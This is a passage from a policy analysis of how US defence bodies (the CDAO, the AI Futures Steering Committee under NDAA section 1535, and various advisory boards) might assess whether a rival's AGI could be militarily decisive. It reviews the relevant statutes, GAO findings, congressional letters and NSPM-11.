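On either reading he compared two risks without estimating either. The harm from delay depends on how quickly rivals are fielding AI and how much it helps them. The harm from an unreliable model depends on what the model is used for. A poor draft of a report to Congress wastes an afternoon, while an error in Agent Network could send a missile into the wrong building. It would be reasonable to accept much more risk in the first case than in the second, but the sentence covers both.

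### Testing the models already in use

Congress gave the office a more cautious task three weeks before Hegseth signed the strategy. Section 1533 of the NDAA for fiscal 2026, whose text is in AGORA, sets a sequence of four deadlines.

By June 1, 2026, the secretary had to set up the assessment team under the head of the CDAO. Its members come from the services, the commands, the Joint Staff and the offices of the officials who oversee the department's research, run its computer networks and buy its equipment.

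By January 1, 2027, the secretary must choose organizations to lead on particular uses of AI, based on their expertise in the subject and their ability to set standards for it. A medical command might lead on diagnostic software, for example. The law already names the CDAO as the lead for business systems and assigns it to advise the whole department on commercial models.

The team must finish its framework by June 1, 2027. The framework must cover performance, testing, security, ethics, what developers must document and how long a result stays valid. Riskier uses should require more testing, so a model that helps choose targets should be tested more than one that schedules meetings. The department may accept tests that other federal agencies have run.

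By January 1, 2028, the department must have assessed all its "major" AI systems against the framework. A system is major if it is part of an information system where a breach would do serious harm, at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it supports either military operations, training and planning or the department's other functions. The secretary has 30 days after each of the four steps to brief Congress. The team will close at the end of 2030, and another part of the department will take over its duties.

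The schedule fits poorly with the strategy, because a model that reaches the troops within 30 days of its release may be several versions out of date by the time anyone finishes assessing it. Hegseth wants to remove obstacles in testing and certification, among other areas, and has created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. The board therefore cannot waive the deadlines in section 1533, which are set by statute.

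This testing would be valuable if done well, but it would not answer the strategic question, because the law covers only systems that the Defense Department has deployed. It excludes a Chinese laboratory's AGI, unreleased models at American companies, and the department's own research systems until it deploys them. Because the threshold is 500 users, the law would also exclude a planning tool used by 40 officers, even if that tool changed how the United States planned to fight for Taiwan.

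A test result would still be one of the few hard numbers a net assessor has. If a model planned supply convoys correctly 97 percent of the time, the assessor could then ask whether Chinese officers trust their own models as much, and whether better convoys would matter in a war that missiles might decide at sea.

### Three posts out of ten

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has assessed the CDAO's existing work on "Responsible AI", the department's term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, found that the CDAO, which has a division for this work, faced "collaboration and workforce challenges" in carrying it out.

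By February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorized posts, as Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring after its move. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still unfinished. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to write a charter and to deal with the staffing problem. These findings come from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

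GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system's output continuously once it was in use. GAO cautioned that ten cases are too few to describe the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February.

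Some of this may have been ordinary disruption. Restructured offices often have vacancies, and the council lapsed partly because its members were busy with a generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk. But the office's own theory, set out in the 2022 plan, was that responsible use speeds up adoption because people use tools they trust. If so, the seven vacancies are slowing adoption.

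The Responsible AI Division had a written mandate, authorized posts and a published plan, but its work did not produce users or deployments, and it lost out to work with a monthly progress report. A small cell in the same office studying the possible effects of AGI in 2035 would have less protection than that. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the report, picks out one Air Force answer in the survey that raises a related problem. The service said that companies' proprietary models gave it too little insight into their data, algorithms and characteristics. A contract can give the Pentagon access to a model without revealing how it works or what its successor will be able to do.

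### What officials have said about AGI

AGI does not appear in the January strategy, the office's mission statement or Stanley's written testimony, though the testimony covers data centers, computing power and drones in some detail.

Since the renaming, it has become harder to tell what officials mean. In November 2026 Stanley announced that the office would use "the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain", as Newsroom America reported. Under Trump's order, "super intelligence" means only what "artificial intelligence" already meant, and some experts consider the phrase more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. Stanley's statement is therefore best read as a slogan about ordinary AI, not as a claim that the department has AI beyond human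 level and expects it to settle wars.

The renaming has also made the office less open. Its new website names only Stanley and his deputy, Andy Mapes, while older versions listed more officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm to Vincent who was running the Maven program, and a source told her that several senior posts were vacant.

At the May hearing, Slotkin asked Michael why winning the AI race mattered and what would happen if China won. He named three dangers. He said China was cheaply copying American models by "distilling" them (training its own models on their output) and was removing the safeguards, so the copies could help with cyber, biological or chemical weapons. The Communist Party could order Chinese companies to build whatever the armed forces wanted, including AI for designing weapons. Chinese intelligence would also use AI more intrusively than Americans had contemplated.

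These concerns are serious, and the second is an asymmetry of the sort that ONA's analysts looked for. But each is about what China could do with models roughly as good as today's best. Michael did not say whether reaching a much more capable system first would give either side a lasting advantage. Slotkin compared the contest to the nuclear race and said that getting to the most capable AI first "does really matter", but she did not explain why. Both put the American lead at 6 to 12 months, and Michael added that it had grown by a few months in the latest evaluation by the Commerce Department's standards institute.

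A later exchange showed more clearly what a net assessment might have contributed. Slotkin asked why, if the race was so important, the administration was letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Michael described a theory that selling older chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and slows China's own chip industry. She asked for evidence that China would become dependent rather than copy the chips. He replied that China could not copy them because too many manufacturing steps were beyond its reach, and that the total number for export was smaller than the 250,000 chips in the largest American data center.

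That answers the point about copying, but not the one about dependence. Whether a rival will relax its own efforts when it can buy a product from its competitor depends on how its leaders and bureaucracies behave. Somebody could study this, as they could study whether Soviet planners would keep spending on air defense if the United States built the B-1. Michael said the White House had decided the matter, and he did not mention any study.

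Stanley's testimony has a similar gap. As a lesson from America's adversaries, he contrasted the $150 to $300 billion that experts think the Chinese state has invested in AI's energy and computing infrastructure over recent decades with tens of billions in coordinated federal investment. But he had already said that American companies spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Including private spending in both countries might reverse the impression that China is investing more. The contrast made sense as an argument for the federal spending on data centers that he was requesting.

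### The case for adoption first

The office's work on adoption may be the most valuable thing the department can do about AI, even to someone who cares mainly about AGI.

One argument for focusing on adoption is that slow fielding can cancel out a short lead in developing AI. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Pentagon takes 18 months to field a new model and the Chinese armed forces take three, Chinese troops will have an equivalent model six months before American troops do. These fielding times are invented, but nine months is the middle of the range that Slotkin and Michael gave, and the department has often taken far longer than 18 months to field new software. Hegseth's 30-day target therefore makes sense as an aim even if the department misses it.

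In Krepinevich's historical cases, too, the winners were the countries that experimented, and Britain's early lead in tanks did it little good once its experiments became marginal. Nobody predicted in 2017 that a project to watch drone video would become a command system for a whole theater of war, and its engineers learned that it could by building it. A planner who wanted to know what AI could do for a campaign would probably learn more from using Agent Network for a month than from reading forecasts for a year.

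Adoption is also useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. If AGI arrives soon and proves decisive, the department will need machine-readable data, classified computers large enough to run it, contracts that permit military use, and officers who know when to distrust its answers. It would need nearly all of this if AI improved slowly too. A 20-year forecast, by contrast, could prove wrong and be of little use. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Asymmetric Edge* reports Michael's argument that the department is in the early stages of a change that compresses years of progress into months. If he is right, a long-range study could be out of date before it reached the secretary.

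These are good reasons to have the office, but the department still needs an assessment, because its choices about what to adopt depend on a view of the rival. Hegseth's department asked for about $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group in fiscal 2027, up from $225 million, according to Senator Joni Ernst. That is roughly 2,750 times ONA's old research budget. This may be money well spent if AI mostly improves drones, but some of it belongs elsewhere if AI matters most through scientific research or economic growth. The Army's cancelled vehicles of the 2000s show that the department can energetically adopt a vision of future war and still be wrong about it.

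The CDAO would be badly placed to tell the secretary that AI matters less than the strategy assumes. Its leaders answer for users, deployments and speed, so that finding would count against their own programs. A finding that a rival's AGI could defeat the United States despite rapid adoption would be nearly as unwelcome. Marshall kept his office from recommending weapons partly to avoid this conflict of interest, and it would be unfair to expect an office whose whole purpose is to deploy AI to escape it.

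The Chief Digital and AI Office has people who use the newest models every day, and any serious assessment of AI's long-range military effects would need them. Its head sits on the AI Futures Steering Committee, which Congress told to study AGI.

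## The AI Futures Steering Committee and its mandate on AGI

Of the three bodies, only the AI Futures Steering Committee has AGI in its written duties. Section 1535 of the defense policy act for fiscal 2026 requires the committee's thirteen senior Pentagon officials to study how AI might reach that level, what adversaries are doing to get there, and how the United States could defend itself. It does not require them to judge who would win, so whether they owe the secretary an answer to that question depends on how broadly they read their duties. It also depends on whether they are meeting at all, which the Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed almost a year after the law passed.

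### From Rounds's bill to section 1535

On July 31, 2025, Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Defense Department. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee, which had already advanced its version of the yearly defense act on July 9, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The idea got into the act anyway, as section 1535. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), traces that section to one provision in the Senate's version of the act and another in the House's, both of which ARI says it helped shape. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) quotes a definition of AGI from an earlier version of the act, and its wording matches the definition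 in Rounds's bill.

House and Senate negotiators kept Rounds's dates, co-chairs and list of members but considerably changed his description of the committee's purpose.

| | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
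| Policy | No separate duty | A policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI |
| Forecasting | The current path of technologies that would support AGI | The forecast path, over several time horizons, of technologies that could enable AGI |
| Adversaries | Their progress toward AGI | Their possible uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Military effects | The "military applications and implications" of AGI | The effects of putting advanced or general-purpose AI into the department's own networks and systems |
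| Adoption | Guardrails, goals, partnerships with companies, and new kinds of funding such as loans | Guardrails, goals, human control, effects on commanders, and resources |
| Meetings | No rule | At least one every three months |

Neither text gives a reason for the new name, but it fits the wider subject. The members can start work without agreeing on whether AGI is near, or even possible. That is sensible, since a system well short of AGI could still matter a great deal in a war. But they could also write a whole report about better chatbots and targeting software without addressing AGI.

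The compromise text does not define AGI, so readers have to supply their own definition. DefenseScoop's news report on the text, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, uses IBM's definition, under which an AI system must match people "across any task". A system that could do nine-tenths of cognitive work would count as AGI under Rounds's bill but not under IBM's definition.

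The rewritten duty on military effects matters most for the secretary's question. Whether a rival's AGI could defeat the United States is plainly one of the "military implications" of AGI, so the committee Rounds proposed could hardly have avoided it. The enacted duty covers only the effects of installing AI in the department's own systems. Congress may have wanted more precise wording, since "implications" could mean almost anything, and it kept separate duties on adversaries. But the change removed the committee's broadest basis for taking up the question.

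### Members and deadlines

Hegseth had until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee. The text of section 1535 in AGORA lists 13 members. Feinberg and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs are the co-chairs. The other members are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries responsible for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the head of the CDAO.

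The committee's members have access that ONA never had. The armed services were sometimes reluctant to share unflattering data with Marshall's analysts, but the services' deputies sit on this committee, along with the official who oversees defense intelligence. Nearly all the members have programs to protect, however. A finding that AGI would make aircraft carriers much less useful would have to get past the Navy's second-ranking officer. Marshall avoided this problem in 1973 by leaving an interagency committee and writing for one reader, the secretary of defense.

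The head of the restored Office of Net Assessment has no guaranteed seat on the committee, and neither does the under secretary for policy. Hegseth could give them seats by memo, since he may add representatives of any part of the department.

The committee's report to Congress, due on January 31, 2027, must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. Once the deputy secretary publishes it, outsiders could check some of the reasoning, which they could almost never do with ONA's work. However, the estimates of Chinese capabilities, which outsiders would most want to check, will probably be in the annex.

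The committee's legal authority expires on December 31, 2027, 21 months after the deadline for creating it. By contrast, Marshall wanted 10 to 20 years of experiments on the military revolution. A short term makes some sense if AI is moving so fast that a long study would be out of date, but it leaves nobody responsible for checking the committee's forecasts afterward.

### Six duties

Three of the committee's six duties concern the department's own use of AI. It must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, and for reducing their risks. It must produce a strategy for adopting advanced or general-purpose AI, with guardrails, ways for people to override a system, measurable goals, and a rough estimate of the money, staff and infrastructure needed. It must also analyze how such AI would affect training, doctrine and budgets, so that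 future commanders know what to expect.

The committee could do all of this well without mentioning China. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists the policy on advanced AI under "Accelerates Safe, Mission-Driven AI Adoption", next to cybersecurity training for the workforce. The wording is also loose enough that the committee could satisfy much of it by studying current products. The chatbots on GenAI.mil are general-purpose AI by any ordinary definition, so a study of how they affect headquarters work would count. The law also does not specify whether "existing" means in December 2025 or on the day the committee writes its policy. Because the target for fielding new commercial models is 30 days, a system that was hypothetical when Congress passed the act could be in daily use before the report is due.

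Of these duties, only the estimate of resources touches on the strategic question. An official who expects AGI to decide wars should ask for far more money than one who expects it to be a better staff assistant. The committee therefore needs some view of AGI's military importance to make the estimate, though it can leave that view unstated.

Forecasting is a separate duty. The committee must analyze how several technologies could lead to AGI, including:

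- today's leading models and "world models", which learn to predict how an environment will behave
- agents
- neuromorphic computing, meaning chips that imitate the way neurons work
- ideas from cognitive science
- new chip designs

The committee must also estimate the infrastructure that new AI systems would need at scale. This is technology forecasting as described earlier, so it would normally produce a range of dates. But the estimate could also help the committee judge how long a monopoly on AGI would last. A rival might take years to catch up if AGI needed data centers that only two or three companies could afford, but a stolen copy might be enough if it ran on ordinary hardware. Section 1535 leaves it to the committee to make that connection.

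The committee must also assess adversaries' possible "technological, operational, and doctrinal trajectories" in using AI, including any attempt to build AGI. This is close to the first half of a net assessment, and it is broader than counting chips because it covers how an enemy would fight. The list omits organization, which Krepinevich would have included.

Finally, the committee must analyze the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI, and develop "options and counter-artificial intelligence strategies" to defend against it. This assumes that a defense exists. If an adversary's AGI were strategically decisive, the United States could not offset it. The committee might discover this by trying and failing to write a strategy, which would be the most important finding it could report to the secretary. But it could also miss the problem if it listed plausible countermeasures,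 such as better cyber defense and faster adoption, without asking whether they would be enough.

### Is the question implied?

The committee arguably already has to judge whether AGI would be decisive. It must study adversaries' technology, operations and doctrine, as well as the technical, doctrinal, training and budgetary effects of AI on American forces. Marshall asked for much the same material in his 1972 memo. The members only have to compare the two studies, and they can hardly recommend defenses against a rival's AGI without some idea of how much damage it could do. The law does not forbid the comparison.

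The opposing argument is that the section never uses the words "compare", "balance", "relative" or "advantage". When Congress wanted comparisons in the 2015 act, it required net assessments by name in section 904. In addition, one of the two studies covers how adversaries might use AI and the other covers how American commanders would cope with their own, so an analyst could complete both without considering what would happen if the two forces fought.

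The narrower reading fits the text better. Feinberg could comply with the law by sending Congress a report that covers all six duties in detail but leaves out who would win. The committee must study AGI, and it may choose to consider whether AGI would be strategically decisive.

### Senator Banks asks about an enduring lead

On March 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote to Hegseth suggesting six areas for the committee to study. His office published the full letter in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026).

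Most of his questions are for intelligence agencies. He wanted the committee to identify the companies, scientists and computing suppliers that matter most to Chinese AI, and to find out how Chinese officials think about AGI. He asked how China might sabotage American AI development, and whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese data center from its power use, cooling or chip purchases. He also asked for the department's current estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models, and what information would make the estimate more precise. He wrote that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community in 2025.

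In an item much closer to the secretary's question, Banks asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that progress would speed up sharply, and whether this could give one side "an enduring AI lead over the other". He also asked whether Chinese leaders were aiming for this and how the United States would notice if they were close.

This matters because faster progress turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and some measure of AI capability doubles every six months. American systems are then nearly three times as capable as Chinese ones. If AI research by AI cut the doubling time to one month, a nine-month lead would make them about 500 times as capable. These rates are invented for illustration, and a rival might steal the better system or get the same speed-up itself. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* is one of several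 published analyses of whether and how such a lead might turn into power.

A lasting lead in AI need not be decisive, just as decades of quieter submarines did not decide the Cold War. Someone would still have to work out what the leading side could do with its systems that the other could not survive or copy, and even Banks did not ask for that. His letter also only suggested areas for the committee to consider, without requiring it to study them.

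He also asked the Pentagon to brief congressional staff within 60 days, by May 2. There seems to be no public answer, but this is weak evidence of neglect because the department does not normally announce staff briefings. When Michael, who by law sits on the committee, testified on May 19, Senator Slotkin mentioned that the senators had recently had a classified briefing on the AI race with China, but she did not connect it with the letter or the committee.

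In the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, Michael's opening statement at that hearing does not mention the steering committee either. He said he had cut the department's list of critical technologies from 14 to six. The entry for AI is "applied artificial intelligence". He described his job as delivering "tangible, decisive, and battlefield-ready technology" for the United States, but did not address whether a rival's AI could be decisive.

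### Three or four meetings and no staff

The most detailed critique of the committee comes from the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) say the committee could do some good because Pentagon programs compete fiercely for the leadership's attention, and a deadline from Congress might get senior officials to think about AGI when they otherwise would not. But they warn that committees like this sometimes serve mainly as a signal to Congress.

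Section 1535 provides no staff and no money, so the committee has to borrow both. Its members have full-time jobs running the armed services and the department. Depending on when it started, the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due, which would allow at most eight hours of discussion if each meeting lasted two hours. By comparison, Krepinevich took about a year and a half to produce the 1992 assessment, which was his main task.

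Basumallik and colleagues expect busy members to be tempted to delegate the work to subordinates. Those subordinates would have narrower responsibilities and less authority, and might write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the harder disagreements.

The committee can reasonably delegate the analysis, since four-star officers would not write it themselves, but the result depends on who does. If Michael's staff get the job, the people in charge of adoption will assess whether adoption is enough. Hegseth could instead use his power to add members and bring in the restored Office of Net Assessment. A few of its analysts could then spend months on the comparison, with the committee supplying the access they need. The law permits either arrangement.

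Committees have sometimes spurred action at the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues cite software modernization and autonomous systems as examples. The best-known recent effort on autonomous systems is Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, announced in August 2023. She steered it through a group she chaired with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman also lead the AI Futures Steering Committee. Replicator aimed to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. It fell short of that number but got drones to units sooner than the usual process would have.

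The comparison with Replicator is not encouraging for a study of AGI. Replicator had roughly a billion dollars, an organization to do the buying, and a target that was easy to count. A steering group is good at removing obstacles to an existing program, but the AI Futures Steering Committee has to form a judgment. That is closer to what the National Security Council's standing committee on net assessment was meant to do in 1973, an arrangement that barely started. The long gap between meetings of the department's Responsible AI council is a more recent warning.

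Basumallik and colleagues worry most about 2027, because the committee has 11 months left after its report and nothing more to deliver. They would like it to spend that time updating its policies and spreading them through the department, and they think Congress will have to push for this with letters, hearings and requests for briefings. They suggest that regular briefings, like those that section 1533 requires on model testing, would have helped.

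### Does the committee exist?

As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether Hegseth had set up the committee by the April deadline or whether it had met. In March, Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent", but that may only have meant that the law was new. The department does not have to tell Congress or the public when it creates the committee, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that it has not done so.

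The Pentagon does not appear to have said anything since then. By early December 2026 it had published no member list, charter or account of a meeting that would settle the matter.

More recently, in October, Trump named Emil Michael and three other officials to lead a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the White House's AI task force, apparently the same body, formally adopted its charter less than two weeks later. This group is easy to confuse with the Pentagon's committee because Michael belongs to both. The Pentagon's committee does have a basis in law, but so far it has shown nothing else publicly.

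The committee may be meeting quietly, which would be normal for a group that discusses secret intelligence. It may exist only as a memo with a list of names. Or Hegseth may have missed the deadline, as he seems to have done with the plan for rebuilding ONA. The report is due in any of these cases, and staff could write it even if the committee has never met. If it arrives on time, its publication should be the first good evidence either way, but the Pentagon often sends Congress its reports late.

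Section 1535 sets no penalty for a late report, but Congress has ways to apply pressure. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the Senate's defense bill for the next fiscal year contains many reporting requirements and limits officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Two of its sections restrict travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Michael holds. The Senate could restrict travel money in the same way if the AGI report does not appear.

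### The next defense bill

The fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act gives Congress a chance to ask the question directly. Neither chamber's version had become law by mid-October 2026. The full House had passed its bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). An attempt to bring the Senate bill to the floor failed on July 14 with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, ten short of the 60 needed (LegiScan, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*).

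That bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), has more than a dozen sections on AI, but none mentions AGI or the steering committee in its title. Section 1248 would require a yearly assessment of how much certain AI chips contribute to China's military capabilities. Slotkin asked Michael for this kind of evidence when he defended selling chips to China, but the assessment would cover only China's side. Section 1645 is titled "Strategy and governance for adversarial artificial intelligence". Engineers use "adversarial" for attempts to fool or corrupt a model, so the section could be about protecting American systems rather than about what Chinese ones can do.

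Two proposals went further. In March 2026, With Honor Action (2026), an advocacy group that works with veterans in Congress, sent senators a list of 20 provisions for the bill. One would have required the Pentagon's annual report on China's military power to cover what Chinese development of AGI would mean for "the strategic competition between the United States and China". This is about as close as any proposal has come to the secretary's question. The provision probably did not get into the Senate bill. Section 1237 extends the annual report, but its title mentions only an extension, while the titles of several neighboring sections include "extension and modification".

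The other proposal came from Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, who offered an amendment to the House bill in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative under the head of the CDAO. The initiative would analyze strategic competition with China over AGI and run war games to identify where AGI might disrupt existing war plans or create opportunities for the United States. A separate group of analysts would write a secret assessment of adversaries' military AI at least once a year. The CDAO would have a year to work out how to use its findings on AGI in the military's contingency and campaign plans.

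Harrigan would also define AGI. His definition covers systems that match or exceed human experts across many fields, including weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, persuasion and self-improvement. This suits a defense department better than Rounds's definition. A system that could do most office work but knew little about hacking or biology would be AGI under Rounds's definition but not under Harrigan's. The department would also have to write its own tiers of AGI so that intelligence officers know what to look for.

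The amendment would address several of the steering committee's weaknesses. At least half of the initiative's technical staff would need a graduate degree in a relevant field or equivalent experience, and they could spend 90 days or more working at AI companies. The initiative would have no end date. The head of the CDAO would send recommendations on AGI to the secretary, the president and Congress.

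But the amendment would add to the CDAO's conflict of interest, because one of the tasks is to assess whether the department should run its own secure project to build AGI, and the CDAO could well have a large role in that project. An independent net assessment office that reports to the secretary would be better placed to make the comparison, and the CDAO could supply the technical staff.

With Honor Action and Harrigan evidently did not think section 1535 had already settled the matter. This modestly supports the narrower reading of the law, though they may just have wanted something that lasts beyond 2027. Harrigan's text is only a proposal he submitted to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor.

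## Other boards and offices that could take up the question

Hegseth could assign the AGI question without Congress, either to one of the outside boards that advise him or to the official who runs defense research. President Trump could give it to the intelligence agencies or to the AI task force he announced in October 2026. Neither man is known to have done so. The test for all of these candidates is the same as for the three main bodies: whether they have a written duty, staff who can see the evidence, and a short route to the secretary.

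### The Defense Policy Board

The Defense Policy Board is the outside board whose subject best fits the question. It has at most 20 part-time members, former officials and other outsiders, who advise on strategy. Hegseth disbanded the previous board in April 2025 and announced a new one on June 29, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026). Its chair, Lighthizer, was the US trade representative in Trump's first term. The other 14 members include Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Admiral Chas Richard, who used to command American nuclear forces.

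Under its earlier charters, the board advised the secretary and the deputy secretary through the under secretary for policy. It dealt with strategic planning, the policy side of modernizing the armed forces, and whatever else those three officials raised. A rival's AGI would have fit easily under any of these topics, but the board was not required to consider it.

The board can hear secret briefings, but it has no analysts to spend months on a comparison, so it would be more useful as a reviewer. Nobody has the job of checking ONA's assessments, and a few of these members could do it well. Michael Pillsbury, for example, spent years reading Chinese military writing, and ONA supported his book *China Debates the Future Security Environment* (2000). Richard's experience with nuclear weapons would help him judge claims that a new technology can decide a war.

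Board members can easily lose their seats, however. They serve for one to four years, and the department must renew their appointments annually. Trump replaced many of the Pentagon's outside advisers in late 2020, Secretary Lloyd Austin removed the replacements in 2021, and Hegseth cleared out the Policy Board in 2025. A board whose members change with each administration can't follow a 20-year competition, and a member whose advice annoys the secretary may lose the seat within a year.

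### Investors as advisers

Andreessen's appointment raises a more specific problem. His firm has invested in OpenAI, which agreed in May 2026 to supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, and in Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. He has also published an opinion close to the question, writing in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance in it and the West would not.

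Andreessen has a large financial stake in whether AGI is judged militarily decisive, but his interests don't clearly favor either answer. A finding that it would be decisive could justify large contracts, which might lead an investor to exaggerate AGI's military importance. The same finding could also justify government control of the leading laboratories or a secret state project to build AGI, either of which he would probably dislike. In 2024 he complained publicly that Biden administration officials had wanted to confine advanced AI to a few companies working closely with the government.

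The department's general position, set out in an August 2025 Federal Register notice quoted by the Examiner, is that members must give advice "free from conflict of interest" and must not represent any particular point of view. The law is narrower. It normally bars outside advisers to the government from taking part in a "particular matter", such as a contract, that would affect their own finances. A broad judgment about how AGI would change war probably does not count as a particular matter, so Andreessen could help write one without breaking the rules.

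There is still a good argument for having him, because few people outside the AI companies and their investors know much about unreleased models. The Pentagon has relied on such people before. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the Defense Innovation Board while he was investing in AI companies. The sensible course would be to question investors closely about what the technology can do and leave the strategic judgment to people with no stake in it, which is harder when an investor sits on the board.

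### The science board and the research chief

In early 2026 the Pentagon merged the Defense Science Board, then about 70 years old, and the Defense Innovation Board, created in 2016, into the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. Its members include specialists in autonomy, testing, hypersonic weapons and neural networks, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*.

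Both older boards had worked on AI. The Innovation Board proposed the ethics principles for military AI that the department adopted in 2020 and Hegseth left out of his January 2026 strategy. The Science Board wrote longer technical reports. In a 2016 study of autonomy, it urged the department to adopt the technology faster and to prepare for adversaries who did the same.

The Science Board's way of working would suit a study of AGI better than the Policy Board's. A senior official put a question to the Science Board in writing, and a task force of outside experts with security clearances spent months on it. If the new board has kept this practice, a one-page order would be enough to have it judge whether a rival's AGI would be decisive. But the task force would be mostly scientists and engineers, who could say much more about how soon AGI might arrive and how easily others could copy it than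 about how the Chinese armed forces would reorganize around it.

It is also uncertain how much of the new board's work outsiders would see. The Innovation Board held public meetings, while the Science Board met in private. The merger announcement did not specify whether the new board's meetings would be public, and a Pentagon spokesperson did not answer Washington Technology's question about it.

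Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is the official most likely to write that one-page order. By law, he is the department's chief technology officer and the secretary's main adviser on research and technology. He reports directly to Hegseth and supervises the CDAO and DARPA, so he has better staff and access than anyone else.

His office was even meant to do something like net assessment. In a 2017 plan for creating the post, the department told Congress that the office would include a Strategic Intelligence Analysis Cell to study enemies' capabilities and weaknesses alongside American ones and to follow technology trends around the world. The cell was meant to guide research spending, and after several reorganizations it may look quite different now. Still, a cell with those duties could start studying AGI without any change in the law.

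The drawback is the same conflict of interest that the CDAO has, because most of the AI programs an assessor would have to judge are Michael's.

### What the president has asked of the Pentagon

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed NSPM-11, a directive on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. In the first section of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he promises to "secure a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". This is very close to the definition of a strategically decisive advantage. The memorandum sets this as a goal, but its public text doesn't assign anyone to find out whether such an advantage is possible, or how the United States would know that it had one.

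The tasks Trump gave the Pentagon, many of them shared with other agencies, are mostly about adopting AI and keeping it secure.

| Deadline | Main tasks for the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| September 3, 2026 | Update the directive on autonomous weapons, and review it every year; help to plan secure computing centers and a test range for AI |
| October 3, 2026 | Change purchasing rules so that the newest models from several companies arrive quickly |
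| October 3, 2026 | Help AI companies protect their models from theft and copying |
| October 3, 2026 | Share data and models with the intelligence agencies; train staff to use AI |
| October 3, 2026 | Write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, and standard methods for testing AI |

The director of national intelligence has the duty closest to the secretary's question. The director must give priority to collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens American security or "strategic competitiveness", including chips, models, uses and government policies. The assignment is broad enough that an analyst could include Chinese work on AGI. But it covers only what rivals have and do, with no matching study of American forces.

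NSPM-11 also affects which AI models an assessor could examine. The Pentagon must end its contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, for example by keeping the power to switch off a system that troops depend on. Anyone doing a net assessment of AGI would want access to every leading American model, including those of a company the department had dropped. The memorandum lets agency heads grant exceptions of up to a year for testing, among other reasons, if they report them to the White House.

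A classified annex, which Trump described only as dealing with "sensitive national security issues", was due by September 3. It could contain a task like the one missing from the public text, but nothing in the memorandum suggests that it does.

### What the new memorandum dropped

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024. NSM-25's full title, given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, ends with "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence". NSM-25 made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models before release. A companion framework listed uses of AI that national security agencies had to avoid.

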